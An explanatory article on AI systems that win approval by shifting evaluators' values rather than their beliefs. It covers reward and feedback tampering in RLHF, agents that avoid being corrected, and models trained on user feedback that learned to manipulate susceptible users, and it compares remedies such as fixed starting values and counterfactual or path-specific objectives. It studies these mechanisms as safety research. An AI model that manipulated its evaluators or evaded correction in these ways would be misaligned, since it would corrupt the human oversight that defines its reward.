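# Persuasion that changes an evaluator's values rather than beliefs

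## What it means to change an evaluator's values, and why accuracy tests miss it

Persuasion can change a person's mind about a choice by changing what they believe about the options, or by changing how much they care about one feature of the options relative to another. The difference matters in artificial intelligence because developers train and check many AI systems against human judgments. An evaluator is a person whose judgment of a system's output serves as feedback, reward or approval, such as a paid annotator who picks the better of two answers, a user who clicks a thumbs-up, or a manager who signs off on a plan. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting language models to human preferences, people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the system to produce outputs that the second model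 scores highly.

Because evaluators are part of the world an AI system acts on, the system can raise its reward by influencing the people whose feedback defines that reward. This is called feedback tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as one form of reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task. They illustrate reward tampering with a grid world where an agent is supposed to push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The agent starts with a faulty reward function that favors rocks. Walking past the user corrects the fault, but other squares let the agent rewrite the reward function on its own. An agent that simply maximizes the reward it receives will set the function to reward both objects and then collect both. By their definition,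 a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward, so tampering doesn't require malice.

When the reward comes from a person, tampering with it means influencing that person's mind. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle distinguishes three "levers" by which one person can manipulate another: belief, desire and emotion. He holds that each has its own standard of being in good order, and that truth is a standard for beliefs. One of his cases involves no false belief. Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel chose last time. He sulks anyway, so that Gretel will give his preference more weight than she should tonight. She already knew what he wanted, so the sulking changes only how much his wish counts in her decision.

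### Beliefs, values and the informed judgment

A belief is what the evaluator thinks is true of the options, such as how well each of two software designs protects privacy. A value is the weight the evaluator gives a feature for its own sake, such as how much privacy matters compared with speed.

The words "for its own sake" separate final values from instrumental ones. Someone may want a design with a particular encryption scheme only because they think the scheme keeps data private. If they learn that attackers broke it last year, they will stop wanting it, but they will still care about the same things ultimately. Instrumental values change whenever the beliefs behind them change, so an explanation that corrects someone's beliefs will often, and properly, change what they want. The harder case is a change in the final weights, which are those that would remain after every factual question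 was answered.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how conversations with AI assistants can disempower users, draws much the same distinction using the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort the person's beliefs by leading them to think the land is degraded scrub when it is a forest with endangered species. Or the person might know that the forest matters ecologically, but come under unnoticed pressure in the conversation to adopt the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. In that case, the person's priorities have changed while their factual beliefs remain accurate.

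An informed judgment is the verdict an evaluator would reach with all relevant true beliefs and a given set of values. In *Voting Correctly*, the political scientists Lau and Redlawsk (1997) applied a version of this idea to elections, proposing that a citizen votes "correctly" by choosing as they would have with full information. Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk (2008), in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, describe two ways of measuring this. In the laboratory, people voted in a mock primary and then read complete information about two of the candidates. About two-thirds said they would keep their vote. For surveys, the researchers combined expert judgments of where the candidates stood with each voter's preferences and view of which issues were important. The two measures agreed in over 74 percent of cases.

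Both measures correct the facts and leave the values to the voter. The survey measure requires an explicit record of the voter's priorities, while in the laboratory measure the voter simply decides again after reading. If the reading material had changed what the voter cared about, the laboratory measure would have counted the new verdict as the correct one.

The same idea appears in philosophy as an account of what people really want. *How to vote well*, a post on Cardiff University's philosophy blog, puts it this way: "My true preferences are my fully informed preferences." This is plausible as a remedy for ignorance, but it gives no guidance when informing people also changes their preferences.

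Under the accuracy test, influence is legitimate if it makes the evaluator's beliefs more accurate or moves the verdict toward the informed judgment. The test is useful for detecting persuasion that relies on inaccurate claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a fact-checking model rated 81 percent of the AI systems' claims as accurate, but the factors that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

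Accuracy tests work best when the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether a person's income exceeded a threshold or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers could score every decision against the real outcome, which participants' priorities couldn't change. The explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy, but people followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, including when the AI was wrong. A choice between two designs or two policies can't be scored this way, because the best option depends partly on what the chooser cares about.

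### Two explanations that both pass

Suppose an evaluator must choose between two software designs. Design A scores 8 for speed and 3 for privacy. Design B scores 4 for speed and 8 for privacy. The evaluator gives speed a weight of 0.4 and privacy a weight of 0.6. These weights are final values, meaning they don't depend on any further belief about what speed or privacy is good for. The evaluator multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

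The evaluator starts with one false belief, that B's privacy score is 4. They score A at 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0 and B at 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.0, so they prefer A.

Now an AI system explains the designs. In one version, the explanation only corrects the mistake about B's privacy. B's score rises to 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4 while A's stays at 5.0, so the evaluator switches to B. In the other version, the explanation also dwells on how maddening slow software is, with vivid, true stories of people waiting on it. Afterward, the evaluator gives speed a weight of 0.7 and privacy 0.3. A now scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 and B scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2, so the evaluator chooses A.

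| Evaluator's situation | Weights (speed, privacy) | B's privacy, as believed | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 0.4, 0.6 | 4 (wrong) | 5.0 | 4.0 | A |
| After correction only | 0.4, 0.6 | 8 (right) | 5.0 | 6.4 | B |
| After correction and reweighting | 0.7, 0.3 | 8 (right) | 6.5 | 5.2 | A |

After either explanation, the evaluator has fully accurate beliefs and reaches exactly the verdict that a fully informed person with the evaluator's current weights would reach. Both explanations therefore pass both forms of the accuracy test, even though one leads to B and the other to A.

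Let *w* be the weight on speed, so that the weight on privacy is 1 − *w*. With true beliefs, A scores 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*, and B scores 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*. The two scores are equal when 9*w* = 5, so *w* = 5/9, or about 0.56. An informed evaluator chooses B below that weight and A above it. Someone who started at 0.4 would have to shift by about 0.16 before the verdict changed, but for someone who started at 0.55, a barely noticeable shift of 0.01 would be enough.

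The reweighting is also hard to see from outside. The correction by itself would have switched the evaluator's preference from A to B, but the reweighting kept it at A. An auditor who looked only at beliefs and choices would see an evaluator who preferred A, learned an important fact in B's favor, and still preferred A, which looks like a robust preference.

A defender of the accuracy test could work out the informed judgment with the old weights, 0.4 and 0.6. The standard is then B, and the reweighting explanation fails the test. This may well be the right thing to do, but it adds a requirement to the test, that the old weights be used. The evaluator's beliefs are equally accurate under both sets of weights, so preferring the old set needs a separate argument about which values have authority.

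It is not obvious that every such shift is wrong. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that manipulation need not involve false beliefs. But it also mentions graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may tell a smoker nothing new and still do not seem clearly manipulative. Critics of advertising have long complained that influence can work on desires directly. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* presents that charge alongside replies that advertising seldom manipulates anyone. The example of the two designs shows only that an accuracy test cannot tell an acceptable change of weights from an objectionable one, since it does not detect the change.

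Current evaluations of AI systems differ in whether they would detect a change in values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as honest and rational argument that leads people to "authentically endorse their new beliefs", but this definition doesn't mention new priorities. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a shift in either belief or preference can raise the same "belief change" score. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well assistants support their users' agency, uses separate scales for facts and values. One scale takes points off an answer that leaves a user's factual error uncorrected, and another takes points off for pressing users to abandon a value they have stated or subtly steering them away from it. On scales like these, the reweighting explanation could score well on facts and badly on values.

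### How a reward for approval can favor the reweighting

Suppose the AI system has produced design A and receives a reward if the evaluator approves it. If the system leaves the evaluator's false belief in place, it wins approval but fails the accuracy test. If it only corrects the belief, the evaluator prefers B and the system loses the reward. If it corrects the belief and also shifts the evaluator's weights, it wins approval and passes the test. An overseer who penalizes inaccuracy but still rewards approval therefore discourages the system from deceiving the evaluator but not from changing the evaluator's weights.

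A system with no stake in design A could also gain if it delivers whichever design the evaluator prefers and its reward is the score the evaluator gives. The correction alone earns 6.4 and the reweighting earns 6.5, which is almost the same. But the preferred design's score is lowest, about 5.8, at the flip point and rises to 8 as the weight on speed approaches either 0 or 1, so an evaluator who cares about only one thing is easier to please than one who is torn. The system could therefore also gain by pushing the evaluator further in the direction they already lean, toward privacy and design B, which would leave the verdict unchanged.

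*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more lifelike case. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximize her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but is truly satisfied. The usual training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, and the paper develops formal models in which they can change.

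Cases like Alice's also make feedback tampering harder to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues quote a narrower definition from Everitt and colleagues, in which the tampering system obtains feedback that "boosts agent reward but not user utility". Whether the reweighting explanation did that depends on whether utility is measured with the evaluator's old weights or the new ones. Under the old weights, the evaluator gave up a design worth 6.4 for one worth 5.0, but under the new weights, the design they gave up is worth 5.2 and the one they got is worth 6.5.

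Approval gives systems an incentive to change evaluators' values, but the evidence that it teaches them to do so is still indirect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who would reward it, even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, and to behave well with the rest. But they mostly learned to lie and encourage bad decisions, and simulated users have no lasting values to change. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, describe a related weakness in RLHF, where the model in training can influence the preference data that developers use to train it. A comparison in such data shows which answer the evaluator preferred, but not whether new facts or new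 priorities produced the preference.

Sharma and colleagues found that real users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations in which they were handing moral judgments over to the assistant. This is a correlation, and handing over a judgment is not the same as acquiring a new value. Users gave a thumbs-up much less often than usual when the transcript showed that their value judgments had been distorted, probably because those transcripts often contain expressions of regret. A person whose values have changed smoothly would have no regret to express. There is now little doubt that such changes are possible, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts that were still present two weeks later.

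### Four questions that divide the views

If accuracy cannot choose between the two verdicts, something else has to, and the proposals part ways over four questions.

One question is whose values should count. The candidates include the evaluator before dealing with the AI system, with a weight of 0.4 on speed; the evaluator afterward, with a weight of 0.7; and a hypothetical evaluator who never dealt with the system. The hypothetical evaluator might not agree with the original one. If their weight had drifted to 0.6 on its own, they would have chosen A anyway, by 6.0 to 5.6.

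Another choice is which point in time to take the evaluator's values from. Their values just before the explanation are unaffected by it, but may be hasty or out of date. A year later, their values may be more settled, but the explanation will have had a year to influence them.

Another question is how the evaluator's values changed. The weight on speed could rise by the same amount whether the evaluator thought hard about people who depend on fast software or the system flattered them every time they mentioned speed.

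If values cannot be true or false, the evaluator who gave speed a weight of 0.4 was not making a mistake that an explanation could correct. But suppose they can be, and the correct weight for speed is 0.7. Then the reweighting explanation corrected two errors while the other explanation corrected one, and the accuracy test missed the difference because it checked too few of the evaluator's opinions.

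## Holding the evaluator's starting values fixed

One way to decide whose values count is to use the weights the evaluator held before the AI system's explanation. In the example of the two software designs, B scores higher under those weights, 6.4 to 5.0, so the explanation that only corrects the evaluator's mistake passes and the one that also raises the weight on speed fails.

The best argument for this rule is that it stops a persuader from gaining reward by changing the standard used to score outcomes. If an overseer scores every outcome with weights recorded beforehand, nothing the system tells the evaluator can change a design's score. Design A scores 5.0 whether the evaluator ends up caring mostly about speed or mostly about privacy. A system rewarded with the evaluator's own score for their preferred design can approach 8 by making them care about only one thing. Under the starting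 weights, the most it can get is 6.4, by getting the evaluator to choose B.

Fixing the starting values also respects the person who asked for the work. Alice asked for help with eating healthily, and her assistant's soothing failed by the values she held then, however content she became. The standard is also easy to audit because someone can write it down in advance, as a team does when it freezes a grading rubric before anyone sees an output.

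### Removing the path from action to reward

Whether the incentive disappears depends on how the system computes its reward. Everitt and colleagues study this with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for an agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world, diamonds for the rewards the agent maximizes, and solid arrows for causal influence. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a chain doesn't guarantee that the agent has the goal, but without one the agent can't have it, however capable it becomes.

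An ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives the reward R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>) at time *t*, where S<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world and Θ<sub>t</sub> is the reward function's settings at that time. When the reward comes from a person's judgment, Θ<sub>t</sub> can stand for the evaluator's weights. The agent's first action can then affect the second reward by changing Θ<sub>2</sub>, and the reweighting explanation is a way to exploit this effect.

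An agent that optimizes its current reward function can't raise its score by changing that function. At time *k*, the agent simulates possible futures and scores all of them with the function in force at *k*. It maximizes the sum of R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>) over later times instead of the sum of R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>). Θ<sub>k</sub> was set before the agent acted, so no action can change it.

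The agent can still have an indirect incentive to influence the reward function. It will act on Θ<sub>2</sub> at the next step, so changing the function now changes its own later behavior. An agent that takes this into account when planning has a reason to keep the function as it is. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, such an agent avoids the user, who would have corrected its faulty reward function, and keeps gathering rocks. The equivalent with a human evaluator is a system that discourages people from reconsidering what they care about.

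Everitt and colleagues' remedy is an agent that plans as if its present reward function will govern all its future actions, even though it will switch whenever the function changes. Its plans contain no chain through Θ<sub>2</sub>, so it has no reason to cause or prevent a change. In the grid world, this indifferent agent doesn't avoid the user or step on the squares that rewrite the reward function, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

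The result depends on an assumption that the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This may be roughly true of a number stored in a computer, but it is rarely true of a person's values. An evaluator who comes to care more about speed will buy different software and give different instructions. So an agent can change what the evaluator does by changing their values, and the outcome can score well even by the old values.

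### Learning a fixed target from feedback

Direct learning, another proposal by Everitt and colleagues, removes the changeable reward function. The agent tries to maximize an intended reward function, Θ<sub>\*</sub>, which it never observes. It treats ratings, choices and other data from the user as evidence about that function. By Bayes' rule, the probability it gives to a candidate for Θ<sub>\*</sub> is proportional to the candidate's prior probability times the likelihood of the data if that candidate were correct.

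No arrow runs from the agent's actions to Θ<sub>\*</sub>, so the agent cannot have altering it as a goal. The data affect the reward only by informing the agent's later choices. Under assumptions like those for the current reward function, the agent's only reason to influence the data is therefore to make them more informative about Θ<sub>\*</sub>. This influence is usually welcome, though Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might interrogate a user forcefully to learn more.

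The protection comes from treating the target as fixed. Everitt and colleagues study a single intended task. The designer must supply the likelihood, because the agent never sees Θ<sub>\*</sub> and cannot learn from experience how feedback relates to it. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which a person is more likely to pick the better option when its advantage is larger. This model does not describe feedback that the agent has already tampered with.

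Suppose a direct learner is inferring whether an evaluator's fixed weight on speed is 0.4 or 0.7, starting with even odds. The evaluator knows the true scores and repeatedly chooses between options like A and B. In a simple Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e<sup>−d</sup>), where *d* is A's advantage. At a weight of 0.4, *d* is −1.4 and the probability is about 0.20. At 0.7, *d* is 1.3 and the probability is about 0.79. After the evaluator chooses B three times, the odds are about 53 to 1 in favor of 0.4. Then the reweighting explanation takes effect, and the evaluator chooses A six times, which shifts the odds to about 75 to 1 in favor of 0.7.

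The learner never aimed at this outcome, since in its model the explanation could not change anyone's weights. But it now concludes that the evaluator had a weight of 0.7 all along. Direct learning removes the motive for changing the evaluator's values, but it does not protect the starting values from unintended changes.

A designer could define Θ<sub>\*</sub> as the values held on a particular date and write a likelihood that discounts answers given after persuasive explanations. The learner would then keep 0.4. But it would also discount a sincere change of mind, because an answer that reflects new values carries little information about the old ones. Everitt and colleagues note that a direct learner ignores any update that its likelihood treats as uninformative, and that a badly specified likelihood can misclassify updates. They also describe a variant that learns the reward function people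 would have supplied under a safe default policy, which replaces the starting values with a no-AI baseline.

### A model in which values can move

Carroll and colleagues model possible changes in a person's values as part of the decision problem. A standard Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states, and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward version, the DR-MDP, adds a set Θ of conditions the person might be in, each with its own reward function R<sub>θ</sub>. The transition rule T(s<sub>t+1</sub>, θ<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) gives the probability of each next state and condition, given the present ones and the AI's action. The same event can therefore receive different rewards from different versions of the person. If no policy is best according to every reachable version, Carroll and colleagues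 call the problem normatively ambiguous, and the designer has to decide which version's evaluation to use.

The initial-reward objective uses the person at the start. Over *H* steps, it maximizes the expected value of

U<sub>IR</sub> = Σ R<sub>θ₀</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>), for *t* from 0 to *H* − 1.

This objective keeps the subscript θ₀ fixed whatever happens to the person, whereas an agent that optimizes the current reward function updates its standard at every step. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a developer would approximate this objective by learning a model of a user's preferences once and then training a chatbot against that model in long simulated conversations. If a therapy patient endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer built the model, the chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns after the patient would have begun to question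 them.

In this formalism, θ covers everything in the person's mind that affects their evaluation, including beliefs and emotions. Holding θ₀ fixed therefore preserves the person's mistakes along with their values. In the example of the two designs, the evaluator's complete starting state includes a false belief and ranks A above B. A system with this objective would have no reason to correct the mistake and good reason to deliver A. A sensible version of the starting-values rule has to hold the weights fixed and let the beliefs improve. Carroll and colleagues mention an objective that evaluates events under correct beliefs, but they doubt that current methods of learning rewards can cleanly separate beliefs from preferences.

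### Bob and lock-in

Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts him in an influenced state, and doing nothing returns him to his natural one. Bob's ratings of the two actions depend on which state he is in.

| Bob's state | Rating of doing nothing | Rating of showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

If Bob starts out natural, the initial-reward objective works well. Over five steps, leaving him alone gives a reward of 50, and showing him the material every time gives −500. If he starts out influenced, showing him the material every time gives 500 and leaving him alone gives −500, so the best policy under the same objective is to keep him a conspiracy theorist. If he then recovers by chance and wants to be left alone, the system will influence him again, because the objective does not count his current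 wishes.

This is lock-in, in which the system keeps a person at one set of values and ignores or prevents later, legitimate changes. The rule that protected natural Bob's values now preserves influenced Bob's, because it doesn't distinguish between the two starting points. An earlier AI system, or an earlier session with the same system, may already have shaped the values an evaluator starts with.

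A defender could reply that influenced Bob's values never had authority because someone manipulated him into them. That may be right, but it depends on how he acquired the values. Carroll and colleagues show that the story affects people's judgments by describing another case with the same numbers and transitions. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges when she is tired, but she does when she is energized. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would be less sure about leaving Diana on the couch. Someone who supports the starting-values rule because it gives the right answer for natural Bob may therefore be influenced partly by a dislike of conspiracy theories.

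Lock-in can also work by keeping people from experiences that would change their values. Carroll and colleagues describe a variant of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which a person and a robot earn 25 points for each completed soup. The person also enjoys certain jobs, and doing a job makes them enjoy it more. Let θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, be how much they like handling onions as opposed to delivering plates. Placing one onion in a pot moves θ halfway toward 1. Someone who starts at 0, caring only about plates, would move to 0.5 after one onion and might then want to handle more. A robot that maximizes the initial reward has an incentive to block them from placing the onion, even when placing it would raise the score.

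### Derek, and why value change can still pay

An objective that ignores value change can make people worse off, as in the example of Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if the life would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he finds that he dislikes it, and by his new evaluation every further step is worth −10. By his initial evaluation, being a poet is still the best outcome, so the optimal policy is to push him into the life and keep encouraging him to stay. After 100 steps as a poet, the total by his new evaluation is −1,000.

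Someone who takes ambition seriously may not find this so terrible. Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and people often admire those who persist with difficult work. The example shows that an objective with a fixed standard can lead a system to change a person's values, because the outcome that scores best by the old values includes a change to new ones. This holds whether or not his unhappiness settles whose judgment counts.

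In Derek's case the change in values is a by-product, but a system can also change values as a means to its objective. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. If the AI makes him anxious about dehydration, he will aim for three and drink two. He then meets his original target, so the initial-reward objective favors the change. Charlie's own evaluation falls from −1 to −5, because he misses his new target and worries more. The assumption of a private reward function excludes cases like this, where Charlie's target affects how much he drinks and a system can control his drinking by changing the target.

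The same thing could happen with the two designs if the evaluator refuses to believe the correction and still thinks B scores 4 for privacy. B then looks worth 4 at any weighting, while A looks worth 3 + 5*w*, where *w* is the weight on speed, so the evaluator will choose B only if *w* is below 0.2. A system scored with the true facts and the starting weights gets 5.0 if the evaluator picks A and 6.4 if the evaluator picks B. It therefore gains by making the evaluator almost indifferent to speed. The evaluator ends up with the design that their original values favored, but they still hold the false belief and their priorities have changed.

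Some influence may serve no purpose. Carroll and colleagues imagine an agent whose objective rewards only randomness in its own behavior. Its optimal policy does not depend on people's values, but random behavior might still change them. They therefore say that an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy makes values develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. Everitt and colleagues use the narrower idea of an instrumental goal, which covers only changes that help to produce reward, not accidental ones. An indifferent agent with a private reward function is safe by this narrower definition, but it may still change people a great deal, and the broader definition can count that influence.

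### The precedent from advertising

Economists faced a similar choice of standard when they asked whether advertising makes people better off. On the persuasive view, which dominated economic writing about it in the first half of the 20th century, advertising changes consumers' tastes. If economists judge the result by the old tastes, they may seem to dismiss what consumers now want, but using the new tastes lets the advertiser choose the standard.

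In *Advertising and Welfare* (working paper 1976, journal article 1978), Dixit and Norman tried to avoid choosing between the standards by applying each in turn. They found that in many plausible circumstances a small amount of advertising is socially desirable only if it is profitable, and may be undesirable even then. The market produces too much advertising even when judged by the tastes people have afterward, and even when the advertisers' monopoly profits count as part of welfare. This conclusion is stronger for oligopoly than for monopoly, and strongest for monopolistic competition.

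The reason is that a campaign can increase profit by raising the price of units the firm was already selling. Suppose a firm sells 100 units at 10 dollars each, and each unit costs 6 dollars to produce. A campaign costing 50 dollars lets it sell 105 units at 10.50, so its profit after paying for the campaign rises from 400 to 422.50. But 50 dollars of the new revenue comes from charging 50 cents more for the original 100 units, which only moves money from buyers to the firm. The real gain is the five extra units. By the new tastes, these are worth a little over 10.50 each, or about 22.50 in total above their production cost, which doesn't cover the campaign. By the old tastes, they are worth no more than 10 each, so the gain is even smaller, and the campaign is wasteful by both standards despite being profitable.

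If an influence is bad by both standards, nobody has to choose between them. This could settle some cases of AI persuasion, such as when a system pushes an evaluator toward a design that is worse under both the old and new weights. It cannot settle the original example, where B is better under the old weights and A is better under the new ones.

The standards also agree less often than Dixit and Norman's result suggests. Shapiro (1980) showed in *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on their article, that their analysis fails when there is more than one consumer. It assumes that before the campaign the goods were already going to the people who would value them most by the new tastes, which is usually false. If an advertisement makes one person keen on a product but not another, then by the new tastes, moving units from the second person to the first is a gain that the original analysis omitted.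 By the old tastes the move is no improvement, so the choice of standard matters again.

A deeper objection is that welfare cannot be compared across tastes. Dixit and Norman compare outcomes by one set of tastes at a time, which does not show whether a consumer with new tastes and new purchases is better off than before. In the software example, the evaluator rated the preferred design 6.4 under the old weights and 6.5 under the new, but this difference of 0.1 depends on the convention that the weights add up to 1. If the new weights added up to 2, every choice would stay the same and 6.5 would become 13. Carroll and colleagues note that economists and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons mean anything, both between people and between one person's earlier and later selves.

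This objection is weaker against the starting-values rule than against the alternatives, because the rule only compares 6.4 with 5.0 on a single scale. However, the rule leaves out any benefit or harm that consists in having different values. If someone comes to love music and would not go back, the concerts they attend are still valued by how much concerts mattered to them when music bored them.

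### Letting people revise the record

Lock-in remains the most serious objection, and it becomes more serious if many people rely on assistants that remember what they used to want. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model such a population. Each assistant estimates its user's values and pulls the user toward that estimate, while experience moves the user toward the values that best suit current conditions. The assistant updates its estimate as the user's values change. They find that strong, static alignment can trap individuals and groups in outdated values, and that a more adaptive approach reduces the risk.

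A simplified version of their equations, without social influence or random exploration, shows why. If the assistant never updates its estimate, the user settles at (*w*E + αM)/(*w* + α), which is halfway between the old values and the suitable ones when the two pulls are equally strong. If the assistant updates at all and conditions stay put, the user eventually reaches E. If conditions drift at a steady speed *v*, the user lags by (*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ), so the lag is longer when the assistant updates slowly. Tomašev and colleagues assume the pull rather than measure it, and they also assume that some values suit the times best. They cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform the person who has them. An assistant that anchored people to their current values could keep them from such experiences.

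The best reply is to let the evaluator replace the starting values through a procedure that the AI system doesn't control. The overseer records the evaluator's weights with a date and uses them until the evaluator replaces them. For the two designs, the evaluator might set the weights before any explanation and reconsider them later, away from the system and its materials. If the evaluator then decides that speed deserves 0.7, the new weight applies to the next task, and the system's work on the current task is still scored under the old weights.

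For this to work, the system must not plan around the revision. If it expects the evaluator's future weights to determine its future rewards, it has a reason to influence them now, and carrying out the revision separately won't remove that reason. Everitt and colleagues' indifferent agent avoids this problem because it plans as if the present record will last and then accepts the new one. They also propose combining this indifference with direct learning, so that the agent learns about its target but doesn't resist if the user changes the learning process. Building such an agent may constrain how developers train it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some reinforcement learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, may be naturally indifferent to such changes, while some variants of SARSA may take them into account.

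Carroll and colleagues' calculations show that updating the starting values helps only in some cases. They consider a system that replans at every step, treating the person's current values as the initial ones. The system still pushes ambitious Derek into poetry, but it stops encouraging him once he dislikes life as a poet. Updating doesn't help Bob after he has been influenced, because he asks for more conspiracy theories when the system consults his current values, and periodic retraining records the same request each time.

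A procedure outside the system's control could help Bob more by showing him what he wanted before the influence began and giving him time away from the material. He might still reaffirm his new views, and the overseer would then have to decide whether the earlier record should outweigh the later one. If Bob has used the system for as long as anyone has kept records, there may be no record from before the influence to show him.

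## Using the values the evaluator would have had without the AI

If nobody recorded what Bob wanted before a system influenced him, an overseer could try to estimate what he would want now if the system had not acted. Those values are called the no-AI baseline. On this view, it is fine for people's values to develop, but an AI system shouldn't steer them.

In the example of the two software designs, suppose the evaluator's weight on speed would have risen from 0.4 to 0.5 without the system, perhaps because their work became more hurried. With accurate beliefs, they would then choose B. If the system's explanations raise the weight by another 0.1, to 0.6, they choose A.

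| Evaluator's values | Weight on speed | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | B |
| No-AI baseline | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | B |
| After the AI's added influence | 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.6 | A |

The verdict changes at a weight of about 0.56, so a push of 0.06 from the baseline is enough to reverse it, as is an error of that size in the overseer's estimate. Someone can record the evaluator's starting values in advance, but nobody can observe the baseline, which is the values the evaluator would have had without the AI.

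### Rewards from a simulated alternative

Everitt and colleagues turn this idea into a reward with what they call counterfactual reward functions. The designer chooses a fixed policy, π<sub>safe</sub>, that should have little influence on the person's feedback. The agent then models two worlds, one in which it takes its real actions and one in which it follows π<sub>safe</sub>. If Θ̃<sub>t</sub> is the reward function that would exist at time *t* in the second world, the agent maximizes the sum of

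R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ̃<sub>t</sub>),

where S<sub>t</sub> is the state of the real world. Real actions can change S<sub>t</sub> but not Θ̃<sub>t</sub>. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, π<sub>safe</sub> might walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user corrects faulty reward functions can predict that the correction would favor diamonds, and it gathers diamonds.

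Unlike direct learning, this approach doesn't require the designer to specify how feedback relates to a person's true values. The agent can learn from experience how the reward function changes, provided that the same causes operate in both worlds. But the agent may ignore a real change of mind that would not have happened under π<sub>safe</sub>. If the evaluator reads an accurate explanation, thinks about it for a week and decides that speed deserves 0.6, the agent will keep using 0.5.

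The method also assumes a private reward function, and a person's values rarely satisfy that assumption. A system can therefore still gain by changing the values of an evaluator who won't give up a false belief.

### Cutting one path to the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more general method that removes this motive. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Writing down which preferences people ought to have is difficult and may be unethical, so Farquhar et al. would rather remove any incentive to control those preferences than reward the right ones.

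Suppose the designer treats the evaluator's weights as delicate. An explanation can raise the system's reward by correcting a belief or by changing the weights. A path-specific objective counts only effects that don't pass through the weights. For a candidate action *a*, the system maximizes the expected value of

U(*a*, Z<sub>ā</sub>),

where Z<sub>ā</sub> is how the delicate state would have developed under a default action *ā*. The calculation uses Z<sub>ā</sub> wherever the delicate state matters, including in predicting what the person does. If the default leads to a weight of 0.5, the simulated evaluator chooses B once their beliefs are accurate. The explanation that only corrects the mistake earns 6.0, and so does the one that also makes the real evaluator care more about speed. The system gains nothing from the reweighting, but it loses nothing either.

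Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which is worth 10, while the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent that evaluates its plans as if the person will stay put takes the long path, but it takes the short one if the person falls in for some other reason.

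This flexibility is a problem when the delicate state is someone's mind. The agent starts each new calculation from the present state, so an accidental change becomes part of the next baseline. If explanations happen to move the evaluator from 0.5 to 0.6, the agent will use 0.6 as the baseline for its next decision.

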